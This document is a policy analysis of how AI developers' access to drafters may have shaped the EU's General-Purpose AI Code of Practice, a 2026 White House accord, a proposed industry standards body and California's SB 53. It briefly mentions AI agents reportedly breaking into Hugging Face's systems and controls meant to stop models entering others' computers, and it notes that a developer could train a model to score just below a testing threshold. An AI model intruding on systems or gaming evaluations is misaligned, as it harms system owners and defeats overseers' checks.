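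The plan's match with industry's wishes looks substantial, but the administration already held many of these views. For example, it had issued executive orders on AI education and job training before the plan came out. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which studied submissions to the same consultation before the plan was final, also found that the private sector was "far from monolithic", though it broadly supported light regulation.

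*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia and concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy in response. The US consultation, on AI models that anyone can download, drew 326 comments, and the final report didn't show how they had affected it. Colombia received 73 responses to a draft plan. Six days after the consultation closed, it published a final version with the same structure and content, though the ministry said it had used the responses to refine the plan.

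Australia fits Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion less well. After receiving 510 submissions, its government decided to set up a temporary expert group and linked that decision to what people had asked for. This suggests some response to the comments, although the government may have wanted such a group anyway. Aaronson and Moreno didn't test whether businesses did better than other commenters in any of the three countries.

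California came closer to providing the necessary records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) began as a public draft in March 2025, and its working group received over 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The group explained how it had used the feedback in the final version but didn't say who had asked for what, because it had promised respondents privacy. Outsiders can therefore compare the two versions but can't tell whether developers got more of the changes they wanted than anyone else.

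## Did developers' access change the EU Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice moved toward what large developers wanted on some points, but the public evidence doesn't show that their special access was the cause. The Code is still the closest available test of how such access affects AI rulemaking. Its drafters published three drafts before the final version, so outsiders can see what changed and roughly when. They also held workshops for developers that most other participants couldn't attend.

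### From first draft to final text

The chairs had two sources of advice before they released the first draft in November 2024. These were a public consultation with 427 submissions and a workshop for developers, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, The Internet of Things' copy of the Commission's notice. The first draft drew 354 written responses. The survey on the next draft ran over the Christmas holidays, from 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025, and drew 336. The chairs released another draft in March 2025, nearly a month late, and took comments until 30 March. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

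Most of the evidence concerns the changes between the December and March drafts. Comparing drafts can't show what developers achieved at the workshop held before the first draft. There was no public draft between March and July, so a change in the final version could have been made at any time in those months.

In that last stretch, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission and may have had good information, but he and Oueslati made the allegation in an opinion article and offered no documents to support it.

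### Who could speak to the chairs

The most detailed account of the workshops is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and read confidential lobbying papers. They reported that 15 of the organisations invited to the developer workshops, nearly half the total, were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI were also invited.

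About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share the minutes with these organisations but never did. The organisations could attend working group meetings and plenaries, but had to submit questions beforehand through the online platform Slido. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react to speakers with emojis.

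This kind of vote favours questions that many people already understand. If only one small group has noticed a technical flaw in a definition, its question will probably not reach the top ten, and the group can't follow up if the answer is evasive. A developer in a workshop of about 30 companies has a much better chance of raising such a question and following up.

The other participants also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. This difficulty could matter a good deal if smaller groups depend on alliances for influence, as the American research on coalitions suggests.

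Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them that only minor changes would be possible by then.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the March draft, which offered dedicated workshops to developers and representatives of member states, while the chairs only planned to invite civil society and other industries to additional ones.

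Developers' privileged access is therefore well established. The claim about the minutes is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. The Commission does seem to hold minutes of five workshops. After it described what it held, the researcher Mateus Carvalho listed those minutes in a request for documents on AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests.

### The case for separate workshops

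The AI Act treats developers, the Code's main addressees, differently from other groups. It allows the AI Office to invite them to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act didn't require, and gave developers direct access.

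In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. By headcount, Google was right. If 15 companies were nearly half of the developers invited, there were slightly more than 30 developers among nearly 400 organisations, or about 8%. But headcount is a poor measure of influence here, because developers had meetings with the drafters that other participants couldn't attend.

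None of this is a reason to deny other participants even a summary of what the developers said, with any real secrets removed. A safety group that knew which objections the developers had raised could have tried to answer them in its next written response.

### The consultants

The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help the AI Office run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations managed communications with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written responses.

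Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to developers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

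Summarising responses gives a consultant power over what the chairs learn, since few people will read several hundred submissions in full. A summary could reduce ten pages on discrimination to one line without saying anything false. The investigators didn't report any slanted summaries, but someone could test for bias by comparing the summaries with the original submissions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, although they might compromise the consultants.

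The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They had some precedent for this argument. In 2020 the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the relevant market. In 2023 the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman's record of that case.

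The Ombudsman doesn't appear to have published any outcome for the complaint about the Code's consultants. In 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho described three open AI inquiries, and the complaint was not among them (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

### Four provisions compared

The table follows four provisions from December 2024 to the final Code. The developers' requests come from lobbying papers that the campaign groups obtained and from notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where the chairs explain why they changed the first draft.

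| Provision | December 2024 draft | Request or objection | March 2025 draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of five risks that developers must assess | Google and Microsoft wanted it to be optional | Optional, for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four mandatory risks, but an example to consider when looking for others |
| Copyright checks on data from third parties | Reasonable efforts to get assurances, check that they are plausible and, failing that, sample the data | Google and Microsoft said the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No separate measure |
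| Outside assessment before release | Required if the developer can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Developers opposed a strict mandate in the first draft | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Outside testing after release | Access and legal protection for testers, with a target of 30 days for granting access | Few people objected to the first draft's version | Kept, but without numerical targets | Free access and protection from retaliation, without numerical targets |

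The change on discrimination is the one that most clearly matches a company request. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers, which the investigators took as proof that they had coordinated, though both may have copied it from a trade association. But the companies had sent these papers to member state governments. Those governments held their own meetings with the chairs, and their representatives on the AI Board had to approve the Code. Even if the papers led to the change, the companies may have won it through a national ministry rather than the workshops. They probably made the same argument in the workshops, but the papers aren't evidence of that.

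The investigators somewhat overstated the change on copyright. They contrasted "due diligence" in the December draft with "reasonable efforts" in the March draft, but the December draft had already defined due diligence as "reasonable and proportionate efforts" and said that developers wouldn't have to check a dataset work by work. The more important change was that developers no longer had to assess what sellers told them. Under the December draft, a developer that bought a collection of books had to consider whether the seller's assurances were believable, and examine random samples if the assurances weren't good enough. The March draft only required it to try to get adequate information. The final Code has no separate measure on third-party data, so developers' obligations on this point kept shrinking.

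The chairs documented much better why they changed the rule on outside assessment before release. Developers had told them that there were too few qualified assessors, that assessments might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the rule could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. In December the chairs responded by limiting when developers needed an outside assessor. They also made clear that developers could disagree with the assessor's recommendations, and they excused developers that had searched in good faith but found no assessor.

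These notes are better evidence of influence than a match between texts, because the drafters connected the change to the objections. But the notes don't show how the objections reached the chairs. A developer could have made all three points in its written response to the first draft, as any other participant could.

The rule on testing after release became less exact, although few people had objected to it. The December draft set a 30-day target for giving testers access, which was one of its many "key performance indicators". The chairs had described these indicators as preliminary from the start, and in March they removed them all. They wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Some industry lobbying had attacked the December draft in general terms. *Summary of the AI Act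 Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called its rules "overly prescriptive". Such lobbying may have encouraged the chairs to cut the indicators, but so may their stated aim of simplifying the Code.

### Requests that failed

Developers didn't get everything they asked for. Some respondents to the first draft wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, but it remained a commitment in every later version. Like the December draft, the final Code requires developers to prohibit copyright infringement in their terms of use.

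At least one safety rule became more demanding. The December draft called for developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gave no deadline in days. The final Code sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers might welcome a clear deadline, but they can no longer argue that it was reasonable to investigate for three months before reporting.

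A person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The copyright measure on third-party data disappeared and outside evaluation survived, which is consistent with developers getting more where they pushed harder. But two provisions are far too few to establish this, especially when the campaigners chose their examples to show that the Code had become weaker.

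### Other explanations

#### Pressure from the US government

American officials were attacking European digital rules while the chairs were writing the March draft. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on technology companies, and Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The letter was reported at the end of April, so it probably didn't cause the changes in the March draft, but it could have affected the final version. Corporate Europe Observatory regards the companies and the administration as allies. If so, some of the government's pressure was itself a result of lobbying.

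#### The Commission's competitiveness agenda

The Commission had its own reasons to want a lighter Code. It had already dropped a proposed law that would have let consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. At the Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code wouldn't create "any extra burden". The final text was presented as guidance that added no obligations or burdens to those in the AI Act, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

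This agenda could have softened the March draft even if no developer had met the chairs. But it isn't fully separate from the developers' influence. Virkkunen made the promise about a week after Meta and Google publicly criticised the Code. If their criticism prompted the promise, the companies influenced the Code through newspapers and politics, and the workshops may have added little.

#### Legal objections to the Code's scope

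The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably fails this test, because a simple model that screens job applications can discriminate too. In the December draft, the AI Office noted that "systemic risk" needed a uniform meaning and that its guidelines might be a better place for the list of risks. So officials had doubts about the list before the lobbying over that draft began.

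The same definition also refers to negative effects on fundamental rights, which supports the opposite reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the March draft had interpreted the law too narrowly. It pointed out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. An honest drafter could have accepted the legal argument for the narrower reading, but the law didn't require the chairs to make the change.

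#### Existing company practice

Some defenders of the March draft said it made compliance easier by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Civil society groups replied in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that those frameworks weren't adequate to comply with the AI Act. Developers could have influenced the draft through these frameworks without any lobbying in the workshops. They had decided years earlier which risks to cover in their own policies, and drafters who start from those policies are likely to leave out the same risks. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had worried about this.

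#### The need for signatures

Several large developers had said they wouldn't sign the December version, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It would have embarrassed the Commission if they had all refused to sign a voluntary code. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it.

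If the Code wasn't ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules by law instead. Nemitz and Oueslati thought it should have relied on this power more. But writing such rules would have taken time and started another dispute with Washington, so the companies could reasonably doubt that the Commission would do it.

The need for signatures seems the most plausible general explanation for a softer Code, because it would have given the drafters a reason to make concessions whether or not they agreed with the developers. It also makes the effect of the workshops harder to assess. A developer could announce publicly that it wouldn't sign, as Meta did, but the workshops may have helped the chairs learn which concession would change a particular company's mind. In that case, access would have added to the effect of the threat not to sign.

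### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced about 26 initial signatories, as Kroet (2025) reported. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 companies, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach" and that no Chinese company was on the initial list.

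Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It had called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. In July Meta said that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Meta had been on the list for the same workshops as Google and Microsoft, so access didn't guarantee that a company would accept the Code.

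The signatures aren't proof that the concessions worked, because Google and Microsoft might have signed the December draft as well. Meta's refusal doesn't settle the question either way. Nemitz and Oueslati believe that US companies refused partly to show support for the Trump administration, and if that was Meta's motive, no change to the text would have persuaded it to sign.

### The complaint about energy reporting

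One provision of the final Code led to a formal inquiry, case 3162/2025/MIK. The AI Act requires developers to document how much energy their models consume. If they don't know the figure, they can base it on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Code lets developers omit the figure if they lack "critical information" from the company that supplied their computing power or hardware, according to the Green Software Foundation.

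Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption broke the law. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025, after the Commission replied that it could only approve or reject the Code as a whole.

Anjinho opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy and to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026). She closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages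 Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

An accusation of capture needs a standard of the public interest, and this case comes closer than the others to providing one, because the Code can be compared with the duty that the legislature wrote. It doesn't show whether developers influenced the Code, however, because the complaint was about the text and didn't depend on who had asked for the exemption. A developer that rents its computing power may be unable to get the figures, and the chairs could have recognized that without a developer telling them.

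If the Commission can only accept or reject a whole code, it is unlikely to reject months of work over one bad exemption. A developer that gets the chairs to accept such an exemption can therefore be fairly confident of keeping it.

### How to isolate the effect of access

A better study would compare provisions discussed in the developer workshops with similar provisions that were not. The political climate, the need for signatures and the Commission's wish for simpler rules affected the whole Code. If the chairs softened the discussed provisions more than the others, those pressures would be a less likely explanation.

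Researchers have to compare provisions that developers disliked equally, because developers would have used the workshops to discuss the ones they disliked most. Suppose developers objected in writing to 40 provisions in the December draft and discussed 20 of them in a workshop. The chairs then softened 12 of the 20 discussed provisions (60%) and 7 of the other 20 (35%), so the estimated effect of the workshop is 25 percentage points. If a researcher mistakenly added 20 provisions that nobody had objected to or discussed, and the chairs had softened only one of these, the rate for undiscussed provisions would fall to 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the estimated effect would rise to 40 points. The extra 15 points would come from including provisions that nobody had objected to.

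Even the correct estimate would be uncertain, because with 20 provisions in each group, a gap of 25 points would appear about one time in ten even if the workshops had no effect. Researchers could get more cases by splitting the provisions into single obligations, as Fan and Yao did with environmental rules, and by using all the drafting rounds. A provision that developers first discussed at a workshop after the December draft would be especially useful. If it had stayed the same between the first two drafts despite written objections, and the chairs softened it right after the workshop, the timing would suggest that the workshop caused the change.

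The researchers would also need to score each change without knowing whether the provision had come up in a workshop. They would have to match provisions with similar legal weaknesses, since a drafter might have dropped a legally doubtful rule anyway. They should count changes that tightened rules as well as those that loosened them, because a workshop might have persuaded the chairs that a stricter rule was practical.

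The comparison would still miss some effects. Developers may have raised some provisions only in private meetings with a commissioner or a national ministry, and these would wrongly count as provisions without access. The chairs might also have softened one rule in exchange for keeping another, so a workshop on copyright could have affected the text on outside testing.

Most of the records needed for the comparison seem to exist. In December 2025, to study how civil society had contributed, Carvalho used AsktheEU to request the minutes of five workshops, 354 responses to the first draft, and several hundred to the December and March drafts. In February 2026 the Commission asked Carvalho to cut the request to 15 documents, which would be enough for the minutes but not for the written objections that the comparison also needs. It later sent 17 files in three batches.

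## What access do developers have to the US rules now being written?

In late 2026, the largest US developers are writing some of the newest safety standards themselves. Six of them have agreed with the White House to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and neither side appears to have announced a way for outsiders to comment. Three of the six are also planning a private body that would set standards for testing and auditing. Outsiders can see more of how state laws are drafted, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill.

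### The White House Accord

The minimum standards follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced with the signatories on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the one-page Accord asks for four layers of checks, including outside assessments and independent supervision by the company's board. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

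The public had no draft of the Accord to respond to. The text was still unreleased when Trump previewed it on the day of the signing, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). The rules on disclosing private contacts with US agencies don't cover the Accord, because it is a voluntary pledge and not an agency regulation.

The Accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and they agreed on some. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists them. By December 31 each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. All of this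 is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The White House said that "the signatories committed to having in place minimum internal standards", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The report mentions no common text, government approval of the standards or public comment. Officials may still shape the standards, since Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the only companies the White House named as attending the December meeting were the six signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any small developer.

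There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A company can adopt internal controls without consulting anybody, and these controls are urgent because they are meant to stop models from getting into other people's computer systems. A long consultation could leave the public worse off if it only delayed safeguards that the companies were willing to adopt at once. But the government had 124 days between the signing and the January deadline, which was enough time for a 30-day comment period, at least on what the standards should cover.

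One company's internal standards also matter to outsiders, because they could become the starting point for a binding rule. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027, 12 days after the companies' standards are due. Stan reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting. If it later recommends some, the companies' standards may be the most detailed American text on internal controls that it has. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that companies' safety policies could become the starting point for binding rules in the same way.

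The task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force said it would engage with developers throughout its work. The council could give officials a second source of expertise, but only if it can see enough of the developers' evidence to disagree with them.

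Developers wrote these standards themselves, so the more useful question is whether the standards are weaker than the ones an independent drafter would have chosen. The six texts could provide some evidence if the companies publish them. Suppose five companies require a person to approve an agent's access to any outside computer system, and the sixth requires only an automatic log. The sixth company would have trouble claiming that human approval is impractical. If all six require only a log, outsiders can't tell whether approval is impractical or whether the companies agreed not to require it of each other.

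### A testing framework that outsiders couldn't read

Some developers had already received early access to another federal document. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government tests advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should draw on "technical expertise and broad stakeholder input".

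The White House went through its AI framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). A blog post is weaker evidence than an official record. Goryachev also writes that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release and get protection for their intellectual property in return, and that one threshold in the framework is classified.

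On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security, but warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

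The letter contains no evidence that the companies changed the framework, so it supports a claim of privileged access but not of influence or capture. Seeing the framework early could still have helped the companies even if they changed nothing. A developer that knows which models the government wants to test can submit one a month before its planned release. Even if the framework is sensible, a competitor that learns this only when its model is finished has to choose between releasing it untested and delaying the release by up to 30 days.

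Secrecy also has a safety argument, since a developer that knows the exact threshold for extra testing could train a model to score just below it. But the largest developers are the most likely to build models near the threshold, so it would be odd to brief them while publishing nothing for this reason. The groups also pointed out that Congress needs the framework because it is considering its own rules for the same models. Without it, legislators' staff would have to ask the companies what the government had already agreed to.

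### A standards body run by developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are discussing a body that would give them a much more lasting role. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the public proposal in July 2026, calling for a US-led body that would vet advanced models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the SEC.

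The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing the body before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic、OpenAI和谷歌讨论合作成立AI行业标准机构*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the leading companies would have to set up the body themselves if the US government didn't back it.

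The government's role has shrunk since July. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by early 2027. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers it would have.

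The planned body would write rules on subjects that a public agency might otherwise regulate. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. These details come from 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of press reports. It also reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

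The working group is also discussing whether the body should test models itself, which a centre in the Commerce Department does now. The decision could matter more than any single standard, because government drafters who run tests learn things about models that developers haven't chosen to tell them. If the testing moved to a private body and the government's testers lost their access, drafters would depend even more on the companies.

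FINRA is a poor precedent for a body with no public supervisor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that the SEC supervises FINRA and that public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The piece, whose authors include former chief AI advisers at two federal agencies, still warns that public members can drift toward the industry's priorities. It proposes that neutral funding pay for the specifications of what counts as "safe" and "tested", and that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment. Hassabis had written that the body's funding would probably have to come mostly from industry to hire good engineers and pay for large-scale tests.

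The six signatories of the Accord must hire auditors by December 31, 2026, but the new body may not exist until 2027. Three of those companies could then help write the qualifications that their own auditors have to meet. If the auditors they had already hired lacked some qualification, the companies would have a reason to leave it out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a requirement for accreditation.

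### What developers got in California

The history of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is much easier to trace. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement in early September. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, although it said it would prefer a federal law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

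Technology companies had fought mandatory audits in earlier bills, so they gained when the audits were dropped from SB 53. The advice of the governor's expert group doesn't explain the change, because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured outside assessment. The sponsors had just lost one bill to a veto and may have dropped the audits to avoid losing another. If so, the companies' earlier opposition mattered more than anything they said in meetings about SB 53.

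OpenAI had less success. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, but only for reporting incidents, and signing the EU's Code doesn't count.

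The law's definitions have mattered as much as its deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. This helps explain why, as GovAI reported, Californian officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was below the state's threshold.

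SB 53 leaves state agencies few rules to write. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations on equivalent federal rules, and from 2027 the Department of Technology will recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives an agency a larger role by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations for developers. Developers will therefore have another set of drafters to talk to, but unlike the Accord's standards, these regulations will generally need a public comment period under state law.

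*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut down their models, and SB 53 had lost its audit requirement, so the proposals revive two ideas that developers seemed to have defeated. The Accord's signatories have meanwhile volunteered to hire auditors, but this is only a promise, whereas California could have fined a developer for ignoring a legal duty.

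### Why do leading developers ask for regulation?

Several leading developers say they want stricter rules, which seems to be evidence against the idea that they use their access to weaken the rules. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on September 12, 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). After signing the Accord, Amodei called it only "a start".

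Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the largest companies want to keep competitors out. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called them "a cartel by any other name" and said they were asking for exceptions to competition law. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few American companies deciding what they should be. His argument applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to specific companies.

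Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three rating firms without publishing any criteria for how others could earn it. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. The SEC recognised four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three, and those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. This history shows how an official list of approved evaluators can protect the firms on it, even when the regulator only wanted reliable ratings. The Council on Foreign Relations article makes the same comparison, and its authors don't compete with OpenAI.

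Cohere would benefit from rules that its larger rivals had no part in writing, so Gomez's accusation needs the same scrutiny as the larger companies' warnings.

On the other reading, the companies mean what they say. People who believe their own product could cause a disaster, and that a rival will build it if they stop, have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Employees with less to gain from barriers to competition have given similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The companies have also tried to get federal oversight for their standards body, which fits this reading because a government supervisor could overrule them.

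It also fits Gomez's reading, because the government, unlike a private club, can stop a rival from releasing a model. Under Hassabis's proposal, testing would begin as voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. That condition would appeal both to somebody who feared disaster and wanted to stop reckless developers, and to somebody who feared competition from cheaper ones.

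A drafter can learn little about a developer's motive from general calls for regulation, because both sincere developers and those seeking a barrier to entry would make them. Suppose the drafter thinks the two motives are equally likely. If 95% of sincere developers and 90% of barrier-seekers would call for regulation, such a call raises the chance that a developer is sincere only from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose the drafter proposes that large companies pay for small ones' safety tests. If 80% of sincere developers and 20% of barrier-seekers would accept this, acceptance raises the chance to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a drafter can learn much more from a developer's position on a specific provision than from its general support for regulation.

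#### Size thresholds

An exemption for small companies is the most obvious provision to examine, but a developer's opposition to one doesn't reliably show its motive. The developer may want to burden small rivals, or it may be sincerely concerned that a small company's model can be just as dangerous. SB 53 takes both concerns into account. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of who builds them, but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

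Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is some evidence against the simplest version of Gomez's theory, because the law puts the heaviest burden on the largest companies. But it isn't strong evidence, since Anthropic already published a safety policy like the one the law requires, so complying cost it little. A better test would be whether the leading developers endorse a duty that is expensive for them and cheap for everybody else.

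#### Who accredits the auditors

The rules for approving auditors may be more revealing, because they can exclude competitors without naming them. Suppose the new standards body approves only auditors that have already assessed three of the most advanced models, which seems a sensible way to require experience. Only a few companies build such models, so an auditor could qualify only if those companies had hired it. A small developer would then have to open its systems to a firm whose main customers are the developer's largest rivals, and would probably have to pay whatever the firm charged.

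A sincere developer should be willing to accept published criteria for accrediting auditors, an exam or trial audit open to any firm, and an accrediting body that developers don't control. It might reasonably worry about incompetent auditors, but a hard exam would address that, so concern about quality wouldn't justify insisting on choosing the accreditor.

#### Competition law and slowdowns

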